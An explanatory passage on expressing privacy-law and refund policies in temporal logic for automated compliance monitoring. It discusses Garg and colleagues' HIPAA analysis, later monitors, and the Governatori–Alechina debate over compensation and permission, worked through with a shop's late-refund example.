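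The program checks the log and returns whatever it can't settle. In one example, a hospital may send a patient's information only to her doctor for treatment, or with her earlier consent. Suppose it sends her doctor a message labelled "test" without her consent. The log records who received the message and that she hadn't consented, but not whether a test counts as treatment, so the program returns only that question to the auditor.

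The formulas for HIPAA contain 881 basic conditions, of which 578, or about two thirds, are subjective. Garg and colleagues estimate that a program could settle 402 of those as well if hospitals made a modest effort, for example by using a standard format for messages. That leaves 176 conditions for people and makes 80% of them automatic. By clause, the estimates are:

| Share of the clause's conditions that a program can settle | Clauses |
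|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| 50% to 80% | 29 |
| Some, but under 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

So a program could decide only one clause in five without help. The counts don't measure how much work would remain in practice, because a hospital may apply one clause every hour and another once a year. Garg and colleagues had no data on how often each clause is applied. They counted conditions in formulas and had not yet built the system. Chowdhury and colleagues later built a monitor and ran it on artificial logs with policies derived from both laws. On the HIPAA policies, it was up to 6.5 times as fast as a version of the earlier method, which searches the stored log again for each check.

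Subjective conditions can also affect when a duty is due. Another of their examples gives an organisation 30 days to answer a person's request for her own information, but requires it to answer as soon as that is feasible. The formula uses "until":

request(p) → (¬feasible(p) U≤30d answered(p))

An answer on day 29 meets the deadline, but whether it complies depends on whether an answer was feasible on day 10, which only a person can judge. The same problem arises when a shop promises refunds "as soon as possible, and within 14 days". A monitor can check only the 14-day limit, so an agent that always waits until the 13th day would pass.

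One clause of GLBA, section 6802(c), restricts what an outside company may do with information it received from a bank. Roughly, the company may pass the information on only if the bank could lawfully have done so directly. The definition of lawful sharing therefore refers to itself, and Garg and colleagues report that expressing the clause requires *fixpoint operators*, which allow such definitions. Their program doesn't support these operators, but all of HIPAA's clauses on sending information can be expressed without them.

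### When the shop has already broken a rule

The formulas so far describe what should happen, but laws and shop policies also describe what follows when it doesn't. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that temporal logic may be unsuitable for such rules. In the approach he criticises, a process complies if its formulas are consistent with those for the rules, so a violation appears as a contradiction. But breaking a duty is not a contradiction, and the law often names a way to make up for the violation. A person who does so is still acting legally, though less ideally than someone who never broke the duty.

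He illustrates this with an imaginary privacy act, modelled on Australian law, under which an organisation that collects personal data illegally can make up for it by destroying the data unread. A late refund has the same structure. Suppose the shop has three rules:

- It must not refund a return more than 14 days after the item arrives, unless the customer has agreed to an inspection.
- If it refunds late without that agreement, paying the customer $10 makes up for it.
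- It may deduct an inspection fee only if it had permission to refund late.

A customer returns a kettle and doesn't agree to an inspection. On day 17 the shop refunds her, minus a fee, and on day 18 it pays her $10. The payment compensates for the delay but doesn't give the shop permission to have been late, so the fee breaks the third rule. Governatori presented the matching case from his privacy act to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all of them saw a violation.

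To translate his rules, he introduces an operator ⊗ for compensation. φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some point and ψ holds then or later. For permission he uses F, "eventually". Let A be a late refund, B the $10 payment, C the customer's agreement and D the fee. His formulas then give these results for the kettle:

| Formula | Intended meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without agreement, $10 makes up for a late refund | True, because the shop paid $10 |
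| C → F A | With agreement, the shop may refund late | True, because she didn't agree |
| G ¬A → G ¬D | If the shop may not refund late, it may not deduct a fee | True, because a late refund happened |
| F A → F D | If the shop may refund late, it may deduct a fee | True, because it deducted a fee |

Every formula is true, so the shop appears to comply. The error is in the third row, where the formula treats a late refund that happened as one the shop was allowed to make.

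Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault and not the logic. "The shop may refund late" doesn't mean that it eventually will. They drop the idea of one formula per sentence and instead describe three kinds of trace in ordinary temporal logic:

- Fully compliant: G (C or (¬A and ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: F (¬C and A) and G ((¬C and A) → F B) and G (¬C → ¬D)
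- Violating: F (¬C and (D or (A and ¬F B)))

Each trace fits exactly one of the three. For orders without an agreement to an inspection, the verdicts are what the rules require:

| What the shop did | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Refunded on day 9 | Fully compliant |
| Refunded on day 17 and paid $10 on day 18 | Weakly compliant |
| Refunded on day 17 and paid nothing more | Violating |
| Refunded on day 17 minus a fee, and paid $10 on day 18 | Violating |

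The formulas need two additions before a shop could use them. The first is a deadline for the $10, since "eventually" sets none, and Alechina and colleagues note that a real rule would have one. The second is the earlier formula with F≤14d. Without it, a trace in which the shop never refunds an order counts as fully compliant, because no *late* refund occurs.

The reply resolves the paradox, but Governatori had already limited his claim. He wrote that the example defeats one way of using temporal logic, and that somebody could always work out which traces are acceptable and describe those. He objects that people then do the legal reasoning before the logic is applied. This happened with the third rule. Its condition is "only if it had permission to refund late", but its formula is ¬C → ¬D, because Alechina and colleagues had worked out for the original case that C was the only source of permission.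 If the shop later permits late refunds during a postal strike, the rule's meaning changes even though its wording stays the same, while the formula still treats C as the only source of permission.

A shop can avoid most of this trouble by giving the permission a name. It defines may_delay(o) once, as "the customer agreed to an inspection or there is a postal strike", and uses it in the rules about both lateness and fees. Adding a new ground for delay then takes one edit. The logic still doesn't work out which rule overrides which, so every exception to an exception means rewriting the definition by hand. That seems manageable with a few dozen refund rules, but would be much harder for a tax code. Switching to the standard logic of obligation wouldn't solve the problem, since Governatori says the same paradox arises there.

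The dispute hardly matters for a gateway, which only has to refuse the fee, and fee(o) → may_delay(o) is enough for that. It matters more for the monitor that watches deadlines. Suppose the shop combined duty and compensation into one formula: refund within 14 days, or within 21 days with $10 extra. On day 15 the shop could still satisfy this formula, so the monitor would report nothing, and a late refund with the extra $10 would count as compliant. If the shop keeps two formulas and hasn't paid the refund by the end of day 14, the monitor reports a violation of the first and uses the second to check whether the customer gets the $10.

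Later researchers have put violations into the logic itself. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) defines an obligation with a deadline to mean that a violation will occur at the deadline if the agent hasn't acted by then. This is closer to how a lawyer would describe the late refund. But the definition doesn't allow simultaneous obligations with different deadlines, and the shop might routinely owe one customer a refund by Tuesday and another by Friday.
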